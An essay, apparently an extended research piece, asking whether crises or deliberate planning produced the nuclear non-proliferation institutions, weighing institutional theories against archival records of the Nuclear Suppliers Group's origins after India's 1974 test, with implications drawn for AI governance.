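# Did Crises or Deliberate Design Build the Nuclear Institutions, and What Should AI Governance Expect?

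## The nuclear institutions and the claim that crises made them

The nuclear institutions are the international bodies, treaties and informal groups through which governments promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. One of the oldest, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, dates from 1957. Governments added most of the others later, several of them within a few years of an alarming event: a nuclear test in India, a reactor accident at Chernobyl, the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the attacks of 11 September 2001. This pattern has led to a common account in which crises produced the system piece by piece and nobody planned it. People who work on AI governance, the rules and bodies by which governments and companies control the development and use of artificial intelligence, have begun to treat this account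 as a forecast for their own field.

### What the institutions control

Two steps in producing civil nuclear fuel can also yield the explosive material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, from less than 1% in natural uranium to about 5% for a power station. The same machines can enrich uranium to 90%, the usual threshold for weapons-grade material, and a crude weapon is possible at 60%, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). Reprocessing chemically treats spent reactor fuel to recover the plutonium that formed in it while the reactor ran. That plutonium can be used as new fuel or as the core of a bomb.

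Civil and military enrichment are closer than the percentages suggest, because most of the work comes early, when the plant removes the bulk of the unwanted uranium-238. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, estimates that uranium enriched to 20% has already taken about nine-tenths of the effort needed for a weapon. An enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands is licensed to enrich uranium to no more than 6%, but its technology could make weapons-grade uranium, so it is under international inspection, according to the IAEA's *Inspecting the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

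International law allows a country to enrich uranium and separate plutonium if its purpose is peaceful and it admits inspectors, as Bunn explains in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, and Japan does so. In Iran, Iraq and North Korea, the three countries where outsiders suspected a weapons purpose, the work went on largely at sites the government had not declared. Control therefore consists mainly of checking how countries use the technology and deciding who may buy it. Accidents are a separate worry because fallout crosses borders whatever the reactor's purpose.

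Five institutions carry most of this work:

- The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.
- Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five states may keep nuclear weapons but must not help others to get them, and all other parties promise never to acquire them.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group brings together 48 exporting states that follow common rules on what nuclear goods to sell, and to whom.
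- Under the accident conventions, two treaties of 1986, states must warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and can ask for help in dealing with one.
- The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access in each country that accepts it.

Swan (2020), in *The Future of the NPT*, calls the NPT the foundation of the whole regime, but the treaty has no inspectors of its own. Countries without nuclear weapons keep their right to peaceful nuclear energy and in return must each conclude a safeguards agreement (Gibbons 2021). The International Atomic Energy Agency, which is older than the treaty, does the checking. The Nuclear Suppliers Group relies on the same agency, because its members normally sell reactors and fuel only to countries with full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material and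 facilities, not only imported items. Members also control dual-use goods, which have both industrial uses and uses in making nuclear weapons. They agree on rules by consensus and without a treaty, so they have no formal way to enforce them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

The nuclear institutions divide their work by function. The IAEA handles inspections and accident warnings, while other bodies handle export control. Together, these institutions form what scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no body in charge of the whole. The dispute is over whether anyone intended this arrangement.

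### The claim and its advocates

The usual story of the nuclear institutions is one of crisis-driven accretion, in which they were added one at a time, each in response to a shock, with no overall plan. A shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that exposes a gap in existing rules. The alternative is deliberate design, in which founders start with a plan for which functions the system needs and who should perform each. The usual story rests on four pairs of shock and response.

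| Shock | Gap it exposed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| India's nuclear test, 1974 | Imports for civil use could help a country to a bomb | Nuclear Suppliers Group, first meeting in 1975 |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | No general treaty duty to warn other countries | The two accident conventions, 1986 |
| Discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, 1991 | Inspectors looked mainly at declared sites, and dual-use goods escaped control | Suppliers' dual-use rules, 1992; Additional Protocol, 1997 |
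| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Most rules addressed governments, few addressed terrorists | Proliferation Security Initiative, 2003; UN Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 |

The Proliferation Security Initiative is a set of principles under which states share more information and enforce their own laws more firmly against the weapons trade. The American official John Bolton laid its foundation, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nonproliferation by the numbers*. Resolution 1540 requires every state to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. None of the responses in the table is a new international organisation with its own founding treaty and staff. Governments either gave an existing body more work or agreed on a looser arrangement.

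Lewis Dunn, who led the American delegation to the NPT's 1985 review conference, has argued that shocks can catalyse useful change in the regime. In *On Proliferation Watch*, written after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Dunn (1998) credited India's first test, a quarter-century earlier, with helping to make the main suppliers ready to act together. Iraq gave him a similar example. The IAEA had looked only for diversion from declared facilities and missed what he called a virtual Manhattan Project, then set about revising its safeguards. But Dunn also warned that governments cannot build coalitions "just in time". On his account, a shock makes governments willing to act, but it helps a good deal if someone has already been talking to them. He credited the United States with organising the suppliers when they first met, and the Netherlands with organising the group's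 revival in the early 1990s.

Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021), in *NPT as an antifragile system*, take the idea further. They borrow the word "antifragile" from Nassim Taleb, who uses it for systems that improve under stress, as muscles do. They apply it to India's test and Iraq's secret programme, and find that in both cases the violation led other governments to reaffirm the norm, settle what counted as a breach and adopt new rules. They count a regime as adapted if it gains members or adds features that serve its original goals, and as weakened if it loses members or settles for less. Stress helps only up to a certain level, they add, and only if the system has time to recover. They argue that regimes need stress partly because nobody can predict every threat in advance, which is a direct objection to deliberate design.

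Their argument, though, assumes that a regime already existed when the shock came. By May 1974 the NPT had 78 parties. India was not one of them, and its test counted as a violation only because so many other states had agreed that no new states should acquire nuclear weapons. The shock of 1974 therefore cannot explain the founding agreement.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2023) reads the same history more pessimistically in *The instability of the nuclear nonproliferation regime complex*. She argues that each shock hit institutions already shaped by earlier choices, and that dissatisfied states responded by moving to another forum or founding a rival one. The number of institutions dealing with nonproliferation has grown from a handful in the 1970s to more than fifty, and their rules increasingly conflict. She and the antifragility theorists can both be right that shocks drove this growth, but they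 disagree about whether it helped the regime.

The broadest and most recent version of the claim comes from *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London institute Chatham House. They hold that durable governance regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone" and more often follow a systemic failure. Their nuclear example is Chernobyl, but they use it only as an illustration, and their case studies concern finance, cybersecurity and public health. Because of the word "alone", their claim is consistent with a treaty that experts drafted for years and governments signed after a disaster. In the chapter on how crises lead to action, they add that crises accelerate existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch".

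### Timing, cause and form

The claim contains three statements that can be true or false separately.

The timing part of the claim is that the institution came after the shock. Two dates are enough to check this, but it proves little by itself, because alarming events are so common that almost any treaty will follow one. The NPT came after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and China's first nuclear tests, yet it is not one of the four pairs.

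The causal part of the claim is that the institution would not have been created without the shock. This can be false even when the dates line up, because governments may already have been working on the text. In that case the shock sped up an agreement that was already coming, or perhaps changed its terms. A shock may also be necessary without being sufficient, which is roughly Dunn's position.

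The claim about form is that nobody planned the whole, which can be true even if careful planners produced every piece. The dual-use rules that the suppliers adopted in 1992 cover 67 categories of goods, so they were plainly drafted deliberately, but their drafters were not deciding how the world should divide nuclear tasks among its institutions. If one plan had instead foreseen all the bodies, and governments had adopted each piece when a shock made it acceptable, the dates would look exactly as they would if the bodies had accumulated without a plan.

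The distinction matters for AI because some governance proposals assign functions such as inspection or standard-setting to purpose-built international bodies in advance. If the nuclear institutions grew in response to one shock after another, one might infer that such plans misjudge how governments behave and that the effort would be better spent preparing for a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues draw a moderate version of this conclusion. They think that rivalry between the United States and China and weak international institutions make binding coordination close to impossible for now, and that rapid progress may have to wait until the consequences of inaction become too serious. They still want governments to have treaty frameworks ready "off the shelf" when the crisis comes.

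If only the timing part holds, the nuclear record is no reason to stop planning. If the cause part also holds, a plan may go unused for years but can still determine what governments sign after a crisis. Dividing up functions beforehand would be wasted work only if the form part holds and earlier plans did not influence the separate pieces. These conclusions assume that AI resembles nuclear technology in the relevant ways, but at least one difference is large. Private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes.

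### Five questions for each case

The same five questions can be put to any institution that supposedly came out of a crisis:

1. Had anyone written a plan before the shock?
2. How long did it take to get from the shock to an agreed text?
3. Did the task go to an existing body, an informal group or a new body?
4. What did the response leave out, and when did governments fill the gap?
5. What evidence is there that the response would not have come without the shock?

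How quickly an institution followed a crisis is hard to interpret without knowing whether drafts already existed. Governments adopted the accident conventions five months after Chernobyl, which might mean that fear had overcome their objections or that a text was already prepared. The nuclear suppliers were slower. They first met eighteen months after India's test and agreed on guidelines only in 1977.

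The third and fourth questions concern the form the institutions took. According to NTI, the suppliers' common rules did not cover dual-use goods until 1992, by which time buying them had become a large part of Iraq's weapons effort. That fifteen-year gap is evidence against a master plan, since a planner who saw the whole system would probably have tried to close it. But the evidence is not decisive, because someone may have seen the gap and failed to win agreement on closing it.

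The fifth question is the hardest, because nobody can rerun 1974 without the Indian test. Some evidence can still help. An earlier attempt at the same rule may have failed for lack of support, then succeeded after the shock with little change to the text. Private records may show that negotiators cited the shock as their reason for changing position, or that they were already committed before it happened. If a historian has neither kind of evidence, the claim that a shock "led to" a treaty is evidence only about timing.

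## What theories of institutions predict about design and crisis

The five questions are useful only if different theories answer them differently. Scholars of international relations and public policy have developed two broad families of relevant theory. Design theorists hold that governments foresee a problem and create an institution to deal with it. Accretion theorists hold that institutions grow out of earlier choices and sudden events, so the result may not be what anyone intended. Neither group claims to explain everything, and each borrows from the other.

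### Institutions as solutions to foreseen problems

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, assumed that governments are self-interested and calculating, and asked why they would still tie themselves to common rules. He took his answer from the economics of market failure, in which people miss deals that would benefit both sides. For example, a buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one offers a low price, so owners of sound cars refuse to sell. Similarly, governments cannot be sure that others intend to keep their promises, so they may all turn down an agreement that would leave them better off.

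In Keohane's theory, an international regime is the set of principles, rules and procedures that govern an issue, and it makes cooperation between governments easier. Members get more equal information, further negotiations become easier, and a broken promise becomes a violation that damages a government's reputation. Governments build regimes because they expect these benefits. They can do so without a shock, although Keohane allowed that a sudden and severe crisis can spur them on when no dominant state is organising them. His example was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up after the oil crisis of 1973. He also warned that a regime can benefit its members and harm outsiders, which is a fair caution about export controls, since the sellers write them.

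Keohane's question was why regimes exist at all. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, wanted to know why they differ so much in shape. They concentrated on five features, all of which the nuclear institutions illustrate:

- Membership is the rule on who may join. The NPT is open to almost any state, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group admits only some exporters.
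- Scope is the range of issues covered. The NPT links a promise not to acquire weapons with access to peaceful technology.
- Centralisation is the extent to which a single body carries out shared tasks, as the IAEA does with inspections.
- Control is the way members decide. The suppliers decide by consensus, so any member can block a rule.
- Flexibility is the room to adjust. The NPT's parties agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it.

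They trace differences in these features to four kinds of problem. States may disagree over how to share the gains, they may be tempted to cheat, they may be numerous or very unequal, and they may be uncertain about what others are doing, what others want, or how the world works. They offer sixteen conjectures, each of the form "if a given problem becomes more severe, governments will choose more (or less) of a given feature."

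### One conjecture worked through

One of the sixteen conjectures is that centralisation increases with uncertainty about behaviour. Suppose that two rival states have each promised not to build a bomb. Keohane's numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, can represent the value of each outcome. Mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each state. A state that builds in secret gets 4 while its trusting rival gets 1, and once both are building, each gets 2. Compared with mutual restraint, a secret builder therefore gains one point each year before discovery and loses one each year after it, because the rival then builds too.

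Whether restraint pays depends on how much the government cares about the future. Let *d* be the value it puts on next year's payoff as a fraction of this year's, and *q* the chance that others discover a secret programme in any given year. The expected gains and losses from cheating cancel out at *d* = 1 / (1 + *q*), so restraint pays when

*d* ≥ 1 / (1 + *q*)

If discovery within a year is certain, a *d* of 0.5 is enough for a government to keep its promise. If the chance of discovery, *q*, is one in four, *d* must be at least 0.8. If discovery is impossible, any government that cares even slightly more about this year than the next does better by cheating. Inspectors who raise *q* make the promise credible for governments that would otherwise break it.

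The argument so far supports inspection but not necessarily a single agency, because rivals could in principle inspect each other. One reason for a single agency is that it reduces the number of agreements needed. If each of the 78 states that had joined the NPT by May 1974 had negotiated its own checks with every other, they would have needed 3,003 separate arrangements. Koremenos and colleagues add that a central body can interpret behaviour as well as report it, which helps other states tell an excusable lapse from deliberate cheating. They also point out that a government's willingness to accept IAEA inspection reveals something about its aims before any inspector has visited.

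The conjecture fits what followed the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme. Governments learned that *q* was lower than they had supposed, and by 1997 they had agreed on a text that gave the IAEA wider access. But the crisis account fits equally well, because it took a shock to change the estimate. The conjecture also doesn't explain the delay. Undeclared sites were possible from the day the NPT took effect, and a careful designer could have asked for wider access then. Perhaps someone did and other governments refused because they guard their sovereignty, or perhaps nobody thought hard enough about it. Koremenos and colleagues allow for both explanations, which is realistic but makes their theory harder to refute.

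Export control is a harder case for Koremenos and colleagues. An exporter that ignores the common rules may win the contract, so the temptation to cheat is strong. Two of their conjectures therefore imply that governments should restrict membership and centralise. The suppliers did restrict membership, but they have no central authority. Koremenos and colleagues recognise that one feature can substitute for another. That is reasonable for a single institution, but it means that many different designs would count as rational. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, judged rational-design explanations of informal intergovernmental bodies in general to be weak and incomplete.

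### The charge of explaining origins by later effects

Critics object that functional theorists mistake what an institution does now for the reason it exists. IAEA inspectors check whether countries are keeping their promises under the NPT, but governments cannot have founded the agency for that purpose, because it is more than a decade older than the treaty.

Keohane raised this objection himself. An institution may appear by accident, or for reasons unrelated to the functions it later serves, and observers then explain it by those functions. Showing that the institution works well doesn't answer the objection, because an untried alternative might have worked as well or better.

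He replied that effects can explain causes when people foresee them. An oil company drills because it expects a profit, and it has that expectation before the profit arrives. He thought only one other defence was plausible, a process like natural selection in which arrangements that fail disappear, but he rejected it for world politics because states rarely disappear. Koremenos and colleagues are less strict, arguing that states may survive and still abandon an institution that serves them badly. The countries that generate most patents, for instance, took intellectual property to the World Trade Organization because it had better means of enforcement than the World Intellectual Property Organization.

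Keohane's reply works only where there is evidence of foresight, so testing it requires archival research. A memorandum from before the shock that describes the problem and proposes a body to handle it would support a functional explanation, but an official's memoir explaining twenty years later why the arrangement was sensible would not.

### Early choices that are hard to reverse

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) gives the most exact version of accretion. It limits "path dependence" to processes with increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes another step in the same direction more likely because switching keeps getting harder. Writers often use the term more loosely, to mean little more than that history matters.

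He illustrated this with an urn that holds one black ball and one red. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red rises from one half to two thirds, and a second red raises it to three quarters. The mix of colours eventually settles, but nobody can predict what it will be. The early draws, which are largely luck, influence the mix most, and by the time the urn holds a thousand balls a single draw barely changes it.

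Pierson thought politics especially prone to such processes, partly because formal institutions resist change and partly because people in power can use their authority to gain more of it. He warned that an arrangement's survival does not show that it is useful or was inevitable. Long stretches of continuity follow what he and others call critical junctures, short periods when several outcomes are possible and the choice made shapes what comes later.

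In the urn model, shocks matter most when they come early, which is awkward for the claim that crises built the nuclear institutions. By the time of India's test, the IAEA was seventeen years old and the NPT had been in force for four years. On a strict reading, the formative choices had already been made, and Chernobyl and Iraq came later still, so they could add to the pattern but hardly change it. The critical juncture would then lie in the 1950s or 1960s, before any of the four shocks in the usual account.

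Small additions can still add up over time. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* begins with the British House of Lords, which developed from the thirteenth century out of informal consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners. One kind of gradual change they describe is layering, in which reformers add new rules on top of old ones without replacing them. They expect it where defenders of the old rules can block a repeal but cannot prevent additions. The Additional Protocol is a clear example, since a country accepts it on top of its existing safeguards agreement. A shock can help reformers add rules in this way, but it is not necessary.

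### Sudden problems and ready solutions

Shocks play a larger part in the work of John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how the American federal government comes to take up some issues and ignore others. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his 1984 book as describing three separate streams of activity: problems, policy proposals, and politics, such as changes of mood or of government. Now and then a policy window opens, giving someone a brief chance to join the three. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that many windows open but most close unused, because attention moves to another problem before anyone has solved the first.

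If policy windows are that short, a shock mainly helps people who already have a proposal. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that a plan will predate the shock, but someone who favors the deliberate-design theory might cite the same plan as proof of their own view.

Policy scholars call a shock that draws attention in this way a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to quite different politics. Public outrage over the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill cleanup laws. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. The oil-spill case is the kind of evidence needed to answer the fifth question.

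Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, even for a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. Such a broad definition would also make the theory impossible to refute on timing, because some such event could be found before almost any policy change.

Both men's theories come mainly from American domestic politics, where a single legislature can act once its members are alarmed. A treaty needs the consent of many governments, and a shock that alarms one may not alarm another. International policy windows should therefore be rarer than domestic ones, or produce agreement only among the alarmed governments, which would naturally form an informal group of like-minded states.

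### Existing bodies before new ones

Duncan Snidal, who had helped to found the rational design project, later moved towards the middle. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013), in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, replaced the far-sighted planner with governments that settle for the first option that is good enough. Faced with a new problem, such governments go through four steps in order:

1. They use the institution that already deals with such matters, as they would refer an unknown virus to the World Health Organization.
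2. If several institutions could take the problem, they select one. A trade dispute in North America might go to the regional trade agreement or to the World Trade Organization.
3. If none is suitable, they change one, for example by revising its founding treaty.
4. If that fails as well, they create a new one.

Jupille and colleagues expect most problems to stop at the first step. They expect new institutions to be created rarely and slowly, most likely after a general breakdown or a major crisis, as many were after the Second World War. But institutions can also be created without a crisis. One of their cases is the Mixed Courts of Egypt, international tribunals for commercial disputes. Merchants were calling for such a system by the mid-nineteenth century, as trade through Alexandria boomed, and the courts opened in 1876 after long negotiations.

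Their sequence would explain why none of the four nuclear shocks produced a new organisation. Rational design would explain it too, if the existing bodies were the best choice. The records should show whether governments compared several options, including a new body, as rational design predicts, or stopped looking once something seemed adequate, as Jupille and colleagues predict.

When governments make rules in separate forums for decades, they may end up with a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, observed that different negotiators and interest groups shape the rules in each forum, so the rules tend to clash where two agreements overlap. In the nuclear field, suppliers' freedom to refuse a sale can clash with the NPT's promise of access to peaceful technology.

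Careful drafting of each agreement does not prevent these clashes. Koremenos and colleagues, who founded the rational design project, admit that they analysed institutions one at a time, so their theory explains little about how functions are divided among the nuclear bodies.

### How the answers would differ

The two families of theories are largely compatible, because a shock may determine when governments act while an earlier design determines what they adopt. Keohane explained the International Energy Agency both by the crisis that prompted it and by the secure oil supplies its founders expected from it. Koremenos and colleagues accept that governments often build institutions in stages and that earlier outcomes constrain later ones. They also set aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones, so their conjectures may not apply to some of the moments in dispute.

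For each of the five questions, the theories lead to roughly these expectations:

| Question | Rational design | Path dependence and layering | Policy windows | Use, select, change, create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Was there a plan before the shock? | Yes, and governments were already negotiating on it | Not necessarily; officials extend rules already in force | Yes, but it lacked political support | Not necessarily; the search starts when existing rules fail |
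| 2. How long from shock to text? | No fixed link to the shock; it depends on how hard the bargaining is | Short for small additions, long for any reversal | Short, or no agreement at all | Short if an existing body will do, long for a new one |
| 3. Who got the task? | Whichever body suits the problem, including a new one | An existing body, even if it fits badly | Whichever body the waiting plan named | An existing body, unless all of them proved inadequate |
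| 4. What was left out? | Items that negotiators knowingly traded away | Whatever earlier rules made hard to reach; later layers fill some of it | Whatever the plan omitted; it waits for another window | Anything beyond "good enough", until the gap becomes intolerable |
| 5. Would it have come without the shock? | Yes, perhaps later | Something similar, if earlier choices had already set the direction | Probably not; the same proposal had failed before | No, if governments were content with the old rules |

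Several of these answers fit more than one theory, so they would do little to show which theory is right. An earlier plan fits both rational design and policy windows. Giving a task to an existing body fits almost every theory, since a rational planner would also save money by using an agency that already has staff and members.

A better test is how governments had treated the plan before the shock. If the important governments were already negotiating and had settled most points, design explains the agreement, and the shock explains at most its date. If the same governments had rejected or ignored the plan, then accepted it with few changes after the shock, Kingdon's theory explains the case better. If there was no plan and officials improvised by stretching existing rules, the case is crisis-driven accretion in the full sense.

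A policy window is a less likely explanation if negotiations take years, although governments can commit in principle while the alarm lasts and argue over the details afterwards.

The suppliers' rules of 1977 left out dual-use goods. Such an omission is consistent with deliberate design if the negotiators dropped the item to win agreement, and with accretion if nobody gave it much thought.

The separate cases leave out two further kinds of evidence. One is shocks that led to nothing, which any fair test has to include even though they left no treaty to study. The other is evidence that somebody designed the system as a whole. To show that, a historian would need a plan that assigned several functions to several bodies, written before those bodies existed.

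## Archival histories of India's 1974 test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India exploded a nuclear device underground on 18 May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Most accounts trace the Nuclear Suppliers Group to the test. Government papers released later point to an earlier start, because American officials had asked President Nixon to approve talks with other suppliers six weeks before the test.

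The historian William Burr collected many of the American papers in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, worked mostly from British files, which now cover the group from the 1970s to its revival in 1991. Burr and Stewart agree on most events but not on when the idea for the group first appeared.

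### Two earlier groups

Canada supplied its reactor to India without safeguards, partly because the two governments had agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed. When India began looking for a power reactor as well, the United States called a meeting of Western suppliers. According to Stewart, this Western Suppliers Group of the 1960s gave its members a shared understanding of the problem but no common controls, because France insisted on deciding each export case by case. India thus prompted two suppliers' groups, the first of them years before its 1974 test.

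A separate group grew out of the NPT. The treaty requires safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing nuclear material, but does not list that equipment. Fifteen states began meeting in Vienna in 1971, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what the phrase meant. In 1972 they agreed on a list that became known as the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers IAEA safeguards, according to the Zangger Committee's *History*. Buyers also had to promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosives and to demand the same terms if they resold them. The members published the list only in September 1974. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, blames Soviet delays. India's test may have hurried publication, but the members had already settled the content in 1972.

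The list had two large gaps. It covered goods but not technology, such as the designs and know-how for an enrichment plant, because the treaty clause mentions only goods. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT, also stayed out of the committee. Charles Van Doren, an American arms-control official, later told the British that tying the committee so openly to the treaty had made it unacceptable to France. Britain worked to keep the list as short as possible, according to the archive summary *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), and the committee left out items such as primary coolant pumps and casks for shipping spent fuel.

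### A plan from before the test

In October 1973 Nixon, who had been reviewing American exports of highly enriched uranium, told the Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials from several departments, to propose steps that the United States could take with other suppliers. In a version of their report that the State Department published as *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee*, the officials expected plutonium to reach many countries soon and enrichment plants to spread after that. They gave Taiwan as their example of a country that might hoard plutonium. Guhin told Kissinger in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* that hundreds of thousands of kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium would become available within two decades.

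They also had a commercial motive. The limits they had in mind mostly extended existing American ones, so agreement would cost American firms little and might prevent lost sales by putting all suppliers on equal terms.

The committee's report of 25 March 1974 proposed talks with other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. It described France as the main difficulty, since other exporters might ignore the trigger list if the French sold the same goods without safeguards. In early April the committee's chairman, Kenneth Rush, asked Nixon in *Memorandum NSC–U/DM–122* to approve consultations with suppliers such as West Germany, France, Canada, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union. Washington invited the same six governments to a suppliers' meeting that autumn.

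Nixon approved the plan after the test, and Kissinger passed on the decision on 3 June in *National Security Decision Memorandum 255*. The date suggests that India's test hastened the decision, but the covering note to Nixon, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, mentions only the growth of nuclear power and exports. This omission is weak evidence either way, because staff may have drafted the note before the test. Five days after the test, the White House ordered a study, which the State Department published as *Paper Prepared by the NSC Under Secretaries Committee*. In it, officials wrote that the plan "predated the Indian test" but "now appears even more urgent".

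### Kissinger's choice of a small private meeting

No top American official was pushing the plan before the summer of 1974. Joseph Sisco, a senior State Department official, complained that June that nonproliferation had lost high-level support under Nixon. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had been dismissive of the NPT. After the test, he admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy" and asked for a staff meeting on nuclear exports.

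On 2 August Kissinger decided to go ahead with a suppliers' project, starting with approaches to Moscow and Paris. He wanted other countries to share the work because the danger threatened them first, and he did not want the United States to go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". Stewart traces the idea of a meeting to Kissinger's discussion with his planning staff on 31 July. But the papers Burr collected show that a staff paper had already recommended a forum for exporters on 11 July, and that the proposal for supplier talks goes back to March.

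In late August Kissinger's advisers offered him two formats, a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters or a large public conference. He chose the quiet meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach consensus. That format also excluded the buyers. In October and November the United States sent the other suppliers a paper with five aims, listed in the first five rows of this table.

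| Subject | Plan sent to Nixon, April 1974 | American aims, autumn 1974 | Agreed guidelines, November 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | Not listed | Supply only under agreements on peaceful use | Buyer's government promises not to make nuclear explosives |
| IAEA safeguards | Not listed | On all nuclear supplies and the material they produce | On trigger-list items, but not on the buyer's whole programme |
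| Enrichment and reprocessing | Common principles for enrichment sales; multinational plants where appropriate | "Special restraint" | Restraint; multinational plants encouraged |
| Protection against theft | International guidelines | A condition of supply | A condition of supply |
| Unstable regions | Consider refusing sales | Possible stringent conditions | Suppliers consult on sensitive cases |
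| Buyer's NPT membership | Counts in the decision | Not listed | Not required |

Three of the five aims were already in the plan Nixon received before the test. The other two, on peaceful use and safeguards, resemble conditions the Zangger Committee agreed on in 1972. The clearest change between April and the autumn is that the Americans no longer asked suppliers to take NPT membership into account, probably because France had refused to join the treaty.

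### France's conditions

By late December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, and Japan had not replied. West Germany would attend only if all the main suppliers did, which in practice meant only if France did.

President Ford and Kissinger raised the matter with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in Martinique that month. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Giscard was wary because of COCOM, the committee through which Western governments controlled strategic exports to communist countries. The committee had once taken three years to clear a sale of electronics to Poland. Kissinger assured him that the suppliers would settle common rules and then each sell as many reactors as they liked, without asking any central authority.

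French officials also feared joining what developing countries would see as a cartel, or being isolated within it. According to the British file summary *Page 16 from FCO 66751* (2023), they did not object to the first two American aims but opposed safeguards on a buyer's entire fuel cycle.

In April 1975 the French foreign minister insisted that the suppliers decide by consensus, leave signed contracts alone and keep their meetings confidential. Vest (1975), in *French Foreign Minister's Response on Nuclear Suppliers Meeting*, thought Washington could meet these conditions, and Kissinger gave the assurances on 18 April.

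Seven supplier governments first met in London in April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, by two members of the National Security Council staff, dates the meeting to 23 April, while Burr gives 25 April. The governments met again in June and September and completed their guidelines in November. The usual chronology, which puts the first meeting in November 1975 and agreement on the guidelines in 1977, is therefore wrong on both dates.

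### The dispute over full-scope safeguards

At the first meeting the seven quickly agreed that buyers should renounce nuclear explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on what they bought, guard it properly and demand the same of anyone they resold it to. They disagreed about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and most of all about full-scope safeguards.

Project safeguards, the narrower alternative, cover only the imported plant and the material that passes through it. A country could buy an inspected reactor, learn from it, and run a separate plant that nobody inspected. Full-scope safeguards would cover the separate plant too. Canada, whose reactor India had used, argued hardest for them. French officials objected that requiring them amounted to imposing the NPT on countries that, like France, had refused to sign it.

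In August 1975 Britain explored a compromise officials called "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. Some hoped that France would dislike this almost as much as full-scope safeguards and settle for something in between. The French instead presented a traditional version of the rule as the practical equivalent of what Canada wanted. By Britain's count, four of the seven suppliers favoured full-scope safeguards and two more would go along if France did, but the group decided by consensus, so a single refusal could block them.

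In September, Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger in a second *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* that the agreement within reach would permit a West German nuclear deal with Brazil and French reprocessing deals with South Korea and Pakistan. They still advised him to accept it because the United States had little leverage over either seller, it had promised not to isolate France, and a harder line could end the talks. Kissinger approved.

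The November guidelines closed one of the Zangger Committee's gaps by including technology in their trigger list, such as the know-how to run a gas centrifuge plant. They also barred buyers from enriching uranium above 20% in an imported plant without the supplier's consent. George Vest, who led much of the American negotiation, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself.

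The suppliers kept the text secret for two years while eight more governments joined them. Press leaks and complaints about a "secret cartel" led them to give it to the IAEA, which published it in February 1978.

### Why the meetings stopped

Burr dates the end of the meetings to 1978, but Stewart places the last full session on 20 and 21 September 1977. Jimmy Carter, who became president that January, had reversed Kissinger's approach and pressed the group to adopt full-scope safeguards. France and West Germany refused. French officials talked of withdrawing, saying the group had achieved its purpose, and warned that further meetings would anger developing countries.

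Carter's main worry was reprocessing, and he preferred to deal with it in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study launched in October 1977 that included buyers as well as sellers. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's nonproliferation policy, reported opposition to holding another suppliers' meeting before the study ended. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting.

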